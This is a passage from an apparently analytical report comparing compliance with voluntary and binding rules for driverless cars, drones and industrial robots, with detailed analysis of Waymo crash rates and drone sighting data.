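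The other terms may have been more demanding. For at least two years, Cruise had to send NHTSA regular reports of its mileage in each ZIP code, its software updates, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge its own safety. The SGO requires none of these from companies in good standing.

The public sees less than the regulator because a company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was operating within its design limits, and the narrative of what happened. The agency withholds them until its chief counsel rules on the request. Without them, an outsider can learn that a car hit something, in what month and on what kind of road, but has little chance of working out whether the software was at fault.

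### Permission to fly near airports

Many drone pilots disregard the binding rule that they need the FAA's authorisation to fly in controlled airspace, which surrounds most busy airports. Most who get it use an online system called LAANC, which approves routine requests automatically. The FAA publishes a map of each area, divided into squares, that shows the maximum altitude for automatic approval in each square.

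*Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Wallace, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) compared these approvals with actual flights around Daytona Beach International Airport in Florida. Over 30 days in August and September 2019, a radio sensor that detects drones made by DJI, the dominant Chinese manufacturer, recorded 271 flights. Only 19, or 7 per cent, matched an authorisation for that place and time, according to General Aviation News' *New study shows most drones flying in controlled airspace lack FAA approval* (2020). About a third of the flights exceeded the altitude on the FAA's map. Of these, 41 went above 500 feet, where crewed aircraft routinely fly, and three went above 1,500 feet.

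Flying in controlled airspace without authorisation is illegal, but pilots can get it by routes other than LAANC, the approval process that Robbins called voluntary. The researchers checked only LAANC, so the true share of lawful flights may have been higher than 7 per cent. The timing was also unfavourable, just weeks after the FAA had opened LAANC to hobby pilots. The study covered only one airport and drones from one manufacturer.

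Aloft, a company that provides LAANC approvals, later produced a higher estimate. Using radar data it bought on drone flights around a few airports, it estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of flights in controlled airspace were authorised. The figure is rough because Aloft inferred the total number of approvals from its own market share, and the company also gains if more pilots use the system. Over three successive three-month periods, compliance worsened at Washington's Dulles airport and improved at Las Vegas, which does not suggest that pilots everywhere were gradually learning the rule.

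Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports 688,716 LAANC authorisations from January to November 2025, 9.2 per cent more than a year before. But if flights near airports grew faster than authorisations, compliance fell.

The widest attempt to observe what drones do is *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), known as A50, by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA. ASSURE placed sensors near airports and other aviation sites and recorded more than 5,000 flights from late 2023 to late 2024. Some flights exceeded the general limit of 400 feet, and many took place close to airports and heliports. ASSURE also found far fewer LAANC approvals than expected from the number of flights detected. Pilots without LAANC approval may have had another kind of permission or none at all.

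The A50 researchers did not separate authorised flights from violations, as AIN's *Drones Flying Too High, FAA-backed Study Finds* (2025) points out, so their figures don't show how many flights broke the rules. The same caution applies to their follow-up study, whose findings ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* describes as preliminary. In that study, 58 per cent of operations were above the altitude on the FAA's map, but only 5.3 per cent were above 500 feet. The mapped limit can be very low beside a runway, so a drone at the height of a house may exceed it.

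A more fundamental problem with using these sensors to measure compliance is that they detect Remote ID signals, so they miss drones that break the law by not broadcasting. The pilots of those drones may well be less careful about other rules than the pilots in the sample.

### Remote ID

Manufacturers may not produce most drones for use in the United States without built-in Remote ID equipment. Pilots must fly a drone with built-in equipment, attach a separate broadcast module to an older one, or stay within a site that the FAA has approved for drones without Remote ID.

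Manufacturers and pilots both got extra time. Manufacturers had to comply by September 2022, but the FAA held off enforcement for three months. Pilots had to comply by September 2023, but the FAA announced only days beforehand that it would generally not act against violations until March 2024. According to ASSURE, broadcast modules were scarce and the FAA had not finished processing applications for exempt sites. Those were reasonable grounds for a delay, but the delay made a binding rule close to voluntary for pilots during its first six months.

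By April 2025, more than a year after that grace period ended, the FAA's registration records looked like this:

| Registrations | Total | With Remote ID | Share | Of these, built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% | 81% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% | 76% |

These shares are not compliance rates. Some registered drones no longer fly, some fly only at exempt sites, and some owners may have the equipment but not have updated their records. A hobby pilot can also cover all their drones with one registration, as FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* explains. The total also leaves out people who never registered. GAO cites an FAA forecast of more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025. The 207,665 would be about 21 per cent of a fleet that size.

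The last column of the table implies that roughly 275,000 registrations had equipment that the manufacturer had installed, and about 72,000 had a module that the owner had bought and attached. Those with modules make up 12 per cent of the roughly 596,000 registrations without built-in equipment. For the reasons just given, this is a low estimate of compliance among owners of older drones, but the true rate would have to be several times higher to match what manufacturers achieved by default.

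#### Why pilots had little to fear

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined how the police would use Remote ID. Its report *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal forces GAO contacted knew little about the technology and had received no guidance on it from the FAA. An officer who picked up a drone's signal could not look up the owner and had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also dealt with matters such as drug smuggling by air. A reply typically came within 48 hours, while most of the drone flights that A50 recorded lasted less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed the arrangement with GAO said it would significantly delay a response.

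The situation has since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users retrieve registration details, and in March it showed police at a national conference how to use an application that displays them. But GAO's recommendation that the Department of Homeland Security plan the release of its own application for police is still open. The registration figures above come from the earlier period, when the authorities were very unlikely to contact a pilot who flew without Remote ID.

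#### Whether compliant drones comply

Manufacturers declare their own compliance with the Remote ID rule, though they must let the FAA audit their factories, data and products. At least one declaration was false. In July 2023 the FAA (2023) rescinded its January acceptance of a declaration for the DJI Mavic Pro Platinum. According to the notice, which a drone forum reproduced as *FAA withdraws DJI Mavic Pro Platinum RID compliance*, DJI had told the agency that the model did not comply, and the employee named as its contact said he had never made the submission.

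For six months, the FAA's list included a drone that its manufacturer did not consider compliant. One case is weak evidence of how common such errors are, but it suggests that the agency's review could miss a basic one.

There is little evidence on how the signals perform in use. ASSURE's researchers noticed that some drones broadcast as often as 16 times a second, when the rule requires once. But this observation covered only drones whose signals the sensors had received. Testing a random selection of drones bought in shops would be a better check, because it would also identify any that failed to broadcast.

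### Robots and R15.06

OSHA's enforcement records don't provide a comparable rate for industrial robots. The agency cites employers under the general duty clause or its general machine rules, never under R15.06 itself. The machine rules also apply to presses, saws and conveyors, so the total number of guarding citations doesn't show how many involved robots.

Researchers could count the citations that mention a robot by reading each one, but to calculate a citation rate they would also need the missing number of robot installations inspected, including those where inspectors found nothing wrong. Inspectors also favour dangerous workplaces, so even if they cited half of the robot installations they visited, the share among all installations could be far lower.

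The drone figures suggest that conformity may be weaker in finished robot installations than in the arms themselves, though this is a guess. A small number of companies make most robot arms, and large customers can refuse to buy one that does not meet the standard. But R15.06 also covers the finished installation, including its fences, sensors, tools and layout, which depend on thousands of installers and employers. An employer can buy a conforming arm and then leave a gap in the fence. Only a survey of randomly chosen installations would show how often this happens.

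### What predicts compliance

| Request or duty | Legal force | Complied | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking pledge | Voluntary | 20 (100%) | 20 signatories |
| Self-assessment | Voluntary | 27 (46%) | 59 ADS developers |
| Crash reports under the SGO | Binding | 1,304 crashes reported in 2025 after the June changes | Unknown |
| Remote ID, commercial | Binding | 207,665 (50%) | 415,095 registrations |
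| Remote ID, recreational | Binding | 139,166 (31%) | 456,169 registrations |
| Permission to fly, Daytona Beach | Binding | 19 (7%) | 271 flights by DJI drones |
| R15.06 | Indirect | Unknown | Unknown |

A voluntary pledge has the highest compliance rate in these figures and a binding rule has the lowest, so legal force alone is a poor guide to compliance. The comparison is crude because one row counts companies and another counts flights, and because a pledge's signatories have at least agreed to try. A fairer comparison is how the same kind of company responded to different instruments. About half of driverless-car developers ignored the self-assessment, which they were free to do. Under the SGO, the known failures are late and incomplete reports, which are a different kind of problem from never responding.

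The number of parties seems to matter more, mainly because violations are harder to notice when there are many parties. NHTSA can list in an annex every company that owes it crash reports. The FAA had certified 481,760 remote pilots by November 2025 and recorded more than 1.2 million certificates for the recreational safety test. When violations are less likely to be detected, fines must be larger to deter them. Suppose a broadcast module costs $100 and a pilot without one has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being caught. The fine would have to be $200,000 to make buying the module worthwhile on financial grounds alone. If the chance of being caught were 1 in 20, a $2,000 fine would be enough.

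A small number of companies is not enough to secure compliance either. The 59 developers asked for a self-assessment were easy to identify, but nobody set a deadline or published a list of those who had not responded. The braking pledge had both a deadline and a yearly score for every company. If NHTSA had published a yearly list of the 27 developers with an assessment and the 32 without one, more of the 32 might have published theirs, although they could still have written whatever they liked in it.

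Cost predicts little about who complied across the table. Carmakers fitted millions of vehicles with braking systems, while developers declined to write a document that would have cost $70,600 and pilots flew without an authorisation that takes a few minutes to request. Cost and effort matter more among people subject to the same rule. Under Remote ID, owners of new drones comply by switching them on, but owners of old ones have to learn of the rule, then find, buy and attach a module, and apparently most did not.

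That is a strong argument for placing a duty on manufacturers when the machine can carry it out. More than 96 per cent of the drones in ASSURE's newer data came from DJI, so one company's design decision can determine whether most drones comply, at least among those that broadcast. A manufacturer can build in a transmitter, but the pilot still has to ask for permission to fly near an airport.

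## Crash rates of self-driving cars

Waymo is the only driverless taxi company whose crash rates researchers can compare directly with those of human drivers. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

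### Waymo against human drivers

The strongest independent evidence comes from IIHS. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. They excluded freeways from both figures because Waymo did not yet use them without a driver. They read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

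Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the miles are from the first half of 2026. Waymo counts any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. On that measure it had 0.67 crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Its staff have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the most recent covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that in that study, injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent rarer than for human drivers, and crashes that hurt pedestrians were 92 per cent rarer.

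Insurance claims offer a check that depends less on police practice. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo over 25 million miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 88 per cent lower, and its rate of bodily injury claims was 92 per cent lower.

| Study | Driverless miles and places | Outcome | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) | Who paid |
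|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million; Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin | Crashes worth reporting to police | Police reports, same urban areas | 68% (60–75) | IIHS, funded by car insurers |
| Same | Same | Non-fatal injury crashes | Same | 81% (68–89) | Same |
| Waymo | 271.3 million; the same four and Atlanta | Any injury | Police reports, adjusted for unreported crashes and for where Waymo drives | 82% (79–85) | Waymo |
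| Same | Same | Air bag deployed in any vehicle | As above, without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 82% (77–85) | Same |
| Same | Same | Serious injury or death | As above, without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 95% (85–99) | Same |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million; the same four as IIHS | Bodily injury claims | Claims against local drivers | 92% (statistically significant) | Swiss Re with Waymo |

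We calculated the intervals in the Waymo rows from the company's published counts. They are somewhat too narrow because we treated the human rate as exact. The serious-injury row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. It is also provisional, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case "unknown" until it has the report.

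None of these studies is fully independent of Waymo. IIHS got its mileage data from the company, and Waymo also wrote the crash reports that the researchers read, though it faces penalties if those reports are false.

### Which crashes to count

Human drivers do not report about half of all crashes to the police, including about a third of those in which someone is hurt. Waymo's sensors record nearly everything, and until June 2025 the Standing General Order required companies to report even trivial contact. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of each vehicle involved by less than 1 mph.

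The choice of which crashes to count can reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues began with 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads. Counting all of them over 50 million miles would give Waymo 7.4 crashes per million miles, a rate 83 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The researchers judged 25 of the crashes clearly worth reporting and another 39 possibly so. Counting only the 25 would make Waymo's rate 88 per cent lower than the human rate. They counted both groups, which is less favourable to Waymo.

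Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative, partly because the police had no recorded involvement in about a third of the crashes they judged clearly reportable. But the police were involved in 16 per cent of the much larger group of crashes they excluded. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes. Using 83 instead of 64 would lower the reduction from 68 to about 59 per cent. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so 59 per cent is probably too low, but the difference shows roughly how much the estimate depends on the researchers' judgement.

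A simpler mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers hit each other, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi fleet's crashes usually involve only one of its own vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Only the vehicle figure is comparable with a fleet's rate, and using the crash figure makes any robotaxi company look worse than it is.

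### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo and IIHS use very different benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco. IIHS found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. If 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, the true rate is the reported rate divided by 0.68. That correction raises the IIHS figure for Phoenix from 1.33 to 1.96, almost the same as Waymo's 1.95, and brings the two benchmarks close together in Los Angeles. In San Francisco it raises the IIHS figure only to 1.87, still far below Waymo's 6.71.

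Geography probably explains the rest of the gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo weights the human rate towards the streets where its own cars drive most, which are dense and crash-prone. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a taxi service that works mainly in the city itself. The choice of area also greatly affects the result, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's miles. Replacing 6.71 with 1.87 would lower Waymo's overall reduction from 82 to about 71 per cent.

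Critics object to using the average driver as the standard. Streetsblog (2026), which covers transport and street safety, called the human bar "way too low" in its report on the IIHS study. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a driverless car is never any of these. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average does not make a car "safe", but they regard it as a legitimate baseline. Without robotaxis, their passengers and the people around them would have encountered that same mix of drivers, so the average is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries. A sober and attentive driver is a better standard for judging whether a particular crash was avoidable.

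Newer cars are another possible benchmark, since they have better safety equipment than the average car. Swiss Re found that narrowing the benchmark to vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 lowered Waymo's reduction in bodily injury claims only from 92 to 90 per cent. Waymo can't be compared as thoroughly with professional taxi and ride-hailing drivers, because no public source gives their crashes and miles across the same range of outcomes.

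The results are also weak evidence of how Waymo will perform on fast roads or in a northern winter. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened in the IIHS study areas, and none of the cities gets much snow.

### Fault

All the police-based comparisons count crashes regardless of who caused them. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Miami Beach in July 2026 that shows how broad such a count can be. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into a Waymo that had already stopped. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, and Waymo had to report the crash. Tangermann's *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It's Almost Comical* describes 45 Waymo crashes from February to August 2025, most of which were also clearly not the robotaxi's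 fault.

Judgements of fault usually depend on narratives that the operator wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify these narratives and checked the results against other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party. The model classified only seven of them that way, even though it was instructed to rely on contact alone. Human readers may be less easily swayed by the operator's account, but the IIHS finding that Waymo was definitely or possibly the main contributor in only 10 of 64 crashes depends on the same kind of text.

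Rear-end crashes can be analysed from the recorded points of contact, without the narratives. When human drivers rear-end each other, the numbers of striking and struck vehicles are equal. Jang found that driverless cars rear-ended others only 12 times for every 100 times others rear-ended them (95 per cent interval 5 to 23). IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, although with 13 such crashes the interval just includes no difference. This suggests that the imbalance isn't due to robotaxis braking abruptly, which would cause them to be hit more often than human drivers.

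### Empty cars

A robotaxi driving to its next customer has no occupants to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had people in it, the share was 44 per cent. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between the 28 and 66 per cent injury rates.

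Crashes in which an air bag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 per cent rarer for Waymo. Empty cars can't explain this reduction, because Waymo's air bags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

The larger question is how much traffic the empty miles add. At Waymo's injury rate, robotaxis would need to drive more than five miles, counting empty miles, for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. This large margin is less reassuring if many passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, because their robotaxi trips replace no driving.

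### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little information about their rate. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is roughly 3/n.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US rate for 2022 as 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. The required distance grows as human drivers become safer. It would be 250 million miles at the 2024 rate of about 1.2, and about 273 million at the rate of around 1.1 in NHTSA's early estimates for 2025.

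The national rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, while fleet studies count vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo vehicles were in none over 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. The upper limit on Waymo's rate was 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

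Waymo's cars have since been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles stopped at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and died after being hit by another vehicle. Neither death suggests a fault in the robotaxi, but the human benchmark counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so a fair comparison has to include both. Each one raises the mileage Waymo needs to show a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

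| Fatal crashes so far | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 352 million |

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and been in at least two fatal crashes. A human-driven fleet would have been in about six over that distance. The difference is encouraging, but Waymo needs more miles to establish whether its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. The company agrees that it has too few miles to test deaths separately, and includes them in its category of serious injuries or worse.

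### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles up to the end of 2024, and 50 involving vehicles from Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed. Without mileage data, neither company's crash rate can be calculated.

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period, and at first kept an employee in the front passenger seat. The company publishes miles between crashes for the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars. That is a Level 2 system, which a human must supervise, so the figures don't measure how often the cars would crash without supervision.

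Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go and Pony.ai run large driverless services, but NHTSA's order does not cover their rides in China. China appears to have no public register that would let outsiders match crashes with mileage.

Jang's method works without mileage because it compares only the types of crash each group has. Driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few in which one car turns across another's path. The method can't show whether an operator crashes often. Studies of "driverless cars" in the United States, including Jang's, are mostly studies of Waymo. Companies record the absence of a driver differently, and a researcher who selects only reports that list the driver as "none" gets 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

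### Three state permit systems

California has the most demanding state system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The Public Utilities Commission must also approve any paid passenger service. Companies that test must report every collision within ten days, and each year they report their test mileage and how often the automation disengaged. The department can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023.

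A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets California police send a notice of noncompliance to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, since officers have no driver to ticket. Emergency services can also order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' rewritten regulations, which it proposed in April 2025, require the developer of an ordinary car to complete at least 50,000 test miles before moving from one permit stage to the next. They also call for a safety case.

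Arizona relies on a company's own certification, under a 2021 law, that its driverless car can obey traffic law and bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails. The company also files a plan for dealing with the police. Texas required even less until recently. Its 2017 law required registration, insurance and a data recorder, and stopped cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law, which the state began to enforce in 2026, requires a company to obtain authorisation before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a driver. Texas still relies mainly on the company's own statements, but it can now suspend or restrict an operator that endangers the public.

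### Comparing Waymo across the states

| City | State system | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Reduction, Waymo benchmark | Reduction, IIHS data to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | California, permits | 82.4 | 0.67 | 90% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | California, permits | 67.1 | 0.86 | 65% | 77% |
| Phoenix | Arizona, certification | 92.1 | 0.56 | 71% | 81% |
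| Austin | Texas, authorisation since 2026 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 84% | Too few miles |

Waymo's crash rates are lowest in Phoenix and Austin, where regulation is lighter, but these rates alone do not show that lighter regulation is safer. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers also have fewer injury crashes in Phoenix than in San Francisco or Los Angeles. Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to human drivers differs most between San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it has the same regulators and permits, so state law cannot explain that difference.

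In the IIHS column, the differences between cities are even smaller when the comparison covers only injury crashes, with the reductions in the three cities with enough data falling within five percentage points of one another. For all crashes serious enough to report, IIHS found a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Streetsblog suggested that this gap might reflect inconsistent reporting, which seems likely. More than half of the police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the San Francisco area caused an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix, where the damage threshold for a report is $300 instead of $1,000. Many minor crashes involving human drivers in San Francisco evidently go unrecorded.

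One would expect similar results across states from a company that runs essentially the same driving system everywhere. If Waymo designs its cars to satisfy California, passengers in Phoenix benefit from California's rules without Arizona having to write any. A comparison between states would then show no effect of regulation even if the effect were large. Companies also choose where to launch, and they may start in places with wide roads, good weather and friendly officials.

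Waymo's mileage in Austin is far too low for a useful comparison of crash rates before and after Texas began requiring authorisation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall from Austin's current injury rate, researchers would need about 680 million miles of driving before the requirement and as many after it. Waymo had driven 21 million there in total, and its software would have changed many times while it accumulated the miles needed.

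### Two readings of Waymo's record

Supporters of light regulation can point out that Waymo reached these rates without any federal standard for how an ADS drives. Its cars keep their steering wheels and pedals, so they needed no exemption from existing standards, and the company could update its software without asking permission. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before San Francisco. A demanding federal rule at that time might have delayed the experience that its later record depends on.

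Supporters of binding rules can reply that the company was already subject to some. It drove 55 per cent of its miles in California, under permits that the state had shown it would suspend. It has also had to report its crashes since June 2021. It had driven very little without a human before then (about 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020), so almost the whole record comes from the period of compulsory reporting, and there is no earlier period to compare it with.

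The evidence fits both accounts. One robotaxi company has achieved a low injury rate without a federal performance standard, which refutes the strong claim that no company can. It doesn't show whether a less careful company would do the same. Uber and Cruise both ended their driverless programmes after notorious crashes, so the long record comes from the company that kept operating. A company with a poor crash rate also has good reason not to publish its mileage. And injury rates leave out dangerous behaviour that hurt no one, such as Waymo's failures to stop for school buses.

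Changing the reporting rules could let researchers see the next company's crash record. In 2026 IIHS asked NHTSA to require standard mileage reports from every operator, and Teoh and colleagues recommend breaking these down by month, by place and by whether a human was supervising. Three researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes by hand, and they consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

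## Drone incident data and the withdrawal of a voluntary safeguard

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. Drone operators publish nothing similar, and most of the incidents that regulators count are reports of objects someone glimpsed from a cockpit or the ground. This makes it hard to tell whether any drone rule has worked. The best opportunity to find out came when DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, removed a safeguard it had voluntarily included for more than ten years.

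### Sightings, near misses, collisions and injuries

A sighting is a report that a drone was flying where it should not have been. Pilots, police and members of the public send these reports to the FAA, which recorded 1,674 in 2024, 1,859 in 2025 and 919 in the first half of 2026, according to ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026). Britain's count is narrower and covers unauthorised drones in the controlled airspace of its airports. PoliticsHome (2025) reported 70 in 2024 and 83 between January and 9 October 2025.

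A near miss is a more serious report. The official US definition, quoted in DroneLife (2019), is an incident in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reports a collision hazard. Drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of reported near misses at the 30 busiest US airports in 2024, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Independent's *US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes*. Over a decade the share was 51 per cent, or only 122 of 240 reports. The analysis used a NASA database of voluntary reports from pilots and other aviation workers, so it covers only some near misses.

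Collisions are much rarer. The FAA counts at least 17 confirmed or probable collisions with aeroplanes, helicopters and hot-air balloons between 2017 and April 2026. The NTSB, whose count is stricter, lists three confirmed and three suspected collisions since 2017 (Carey, *NTSB Counts Three Confirmed And Three Suspected Drone Collisions*). In one case, investigators found that the marks on a helicopter's tail matched a typical drone. Unmanned Airspace reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recorded one collision in 2024, in which a 250-gram drone slightly damaged a small aircraft over a Swiss lake. EASA also recorded six serious incidents involving crewed aircraft.

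Injuries on the ground are the least documented type of drone incident. EASA recorded no deaths or serious injuries involving drones in 2024. In the United States, Part 107 requires pilots who fly for work to report any flight that seriously injures someone, but the separate rules for hobbyists do not require this.

Collisions are the most reliable of these counts, but they are too rare to test a rule. At the FAA's rate of just under two a year, researchers would need about 25 years of data before a rule and 25 years after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the rule had halved collisions.

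### How far to trust a sighting

On 29 June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the approach to New York's JFK airport. An inspection found no damage to the aircraft, according to Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026). Three days earlier a United crew had reported a possible drone near Newark, but the FAA, the FBI and local police reviewed the report and found no evidence of one. Another Newark report placed a drone at 16,000 feet, 40 times the usual legal limit and an unlikely height for a consumer model.

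Drone reports have long included such mistakes. The FAA investigated several drone collisions that pilots reported in 2016 and found that the aircraft had instead hit birds, wires or posts, or had suffered a structural fault, according to Safety+Health's *FAA*. The agency has also warned that people may now report objects as drones that they would once have reported as birds or balloons. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobby flyers, reviewed 764 early FAA reports and judged only 27 to be real close calls, according to AVweb's *Drone-Airplane Conflicts Are Rare*. The academy had an interest in a low number, but the FAA's own investigations also found mistaken reports.

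Radar rarely establishes whether a reported drone was really there. When an airliner's crew reported a small black drone near Gatwick in 2025, investigators found nothing on the radar recording, according to the UK Airprox Board (2025), which reviews British near misses. But radar often misses small plastic drones, so the lack of a radar trace does not prove that the crew was wrong.

Pilots also fail to notice many drones. A European project put radio sensors at ten city sites in 2023 and 2024 and detected 2,996 drones that came within one nautical mile of a crewed aircraft, according to Unmanned Airspace. That distance is about 12 times the American threshold for a near miss, so most of these encounters were probably harmless. Still, sighting counts can include birds and balloons and omit drones that nobody saw, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

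Sightings probably follow real drone traffic to some extent. They roughly double between winter and late spring, and hobby pilots fly much more in summer. But light aircraft and party balloons are also more common then.

### The missing flight hours

Drone operators do not have to report how often, how long or where they fly, according to the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*. The agency therefore emailed 97,857 registered owners and pilots, of whom 24.3 per cent responded. It estimated that hobbyists made 21.7 million flights in 2024 and that people flying for work made 16.6 million.

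Dividing the year's 1,674 sightings by this total of about 38.4 million gives a very rough rate of one sighting per 23,000 flights. The total leaves out people who never registered, who may be the most likely to fly near an airport. It also leaves out the 36 per cent of certified pilots in the survey who flew only for fun. People who fly a lot may have been more willing to respond.

The survey also counts flights instead of hours. Americans flew drones for 6.4 million hours in 2024 if the average flight lasts 10 minutes, but 19.2 million if it lasts 30, so the rate per hour is three times as high in the first case. Even an accurate total would include millions of flights over farms and building sites, far from any crewed aircraft. The most useful exposure figure would be hours flown near crewed traffic, which sensors such as those in the ASSURE study could estimate for particular airports.

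### Trends across changes in the rules

Hobbyists in the United States have had to register their drones since December 2015, apart from a gap in 2017 after a court struck down the rule. Drone sightings between February and September rose 46 per cent, from 874 in 2015 to 1,274 in 2016. Registration is very unlikely to have caused the increase, because drone sales were growing rapidly. It may have prevented a larger one, but it is impossible to tell without data on flight hours.

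The effect of the certificate for commercial drone pilots, introduced in August 2016, is no easier to assess. DroneLife reported 145 near misses among aircraft of all kinds in 2015, 302 in 2016 and 385 in 2017. Much of the increase came in 2016, when the certificate existed for only four months.

For Remote ID the FAA's quarterly figures are more useful, because comparing the same quarter in different years removes the effect of the seasons.

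| US sightings | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | | | 382 |
| 2023 | about 312 | | | |
| 2024 | 327 | | | |
| 2025 | 411 | 617 | 532 | 304 |
| 2026 | 320 | 601 | | |

The FAA began enforcing Remote ID against pilots in mid-March 2024, so the first quarter of that year was almost entirely before enforcement. Sightings were 26 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2025, then returned to their early-2024 level in the first quarter of 2026. Over the whole of 2025 they were 11 per cent higher than in 2024. Automatic authorisations to fly near airports grew almost as fast, so sightings may have just kept pace with traffic. These figures do not suggest that Remote ID deterred many pilots, which is unsurprising because so many drones lacked it and the police could seldom use it.

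The European Union adopted its drone rules in 2019, began to apply them at the end of 2020 and has required class marks on new drones since January 2024. EASA recorded seven incidents with crewed aircraft in 2024, which is too few to show whether the rules helped. If the underlying risk stayed the same, chance alone could produce anywhere from three to 14 incidents in a year.

### How DJI's flight blocks worked

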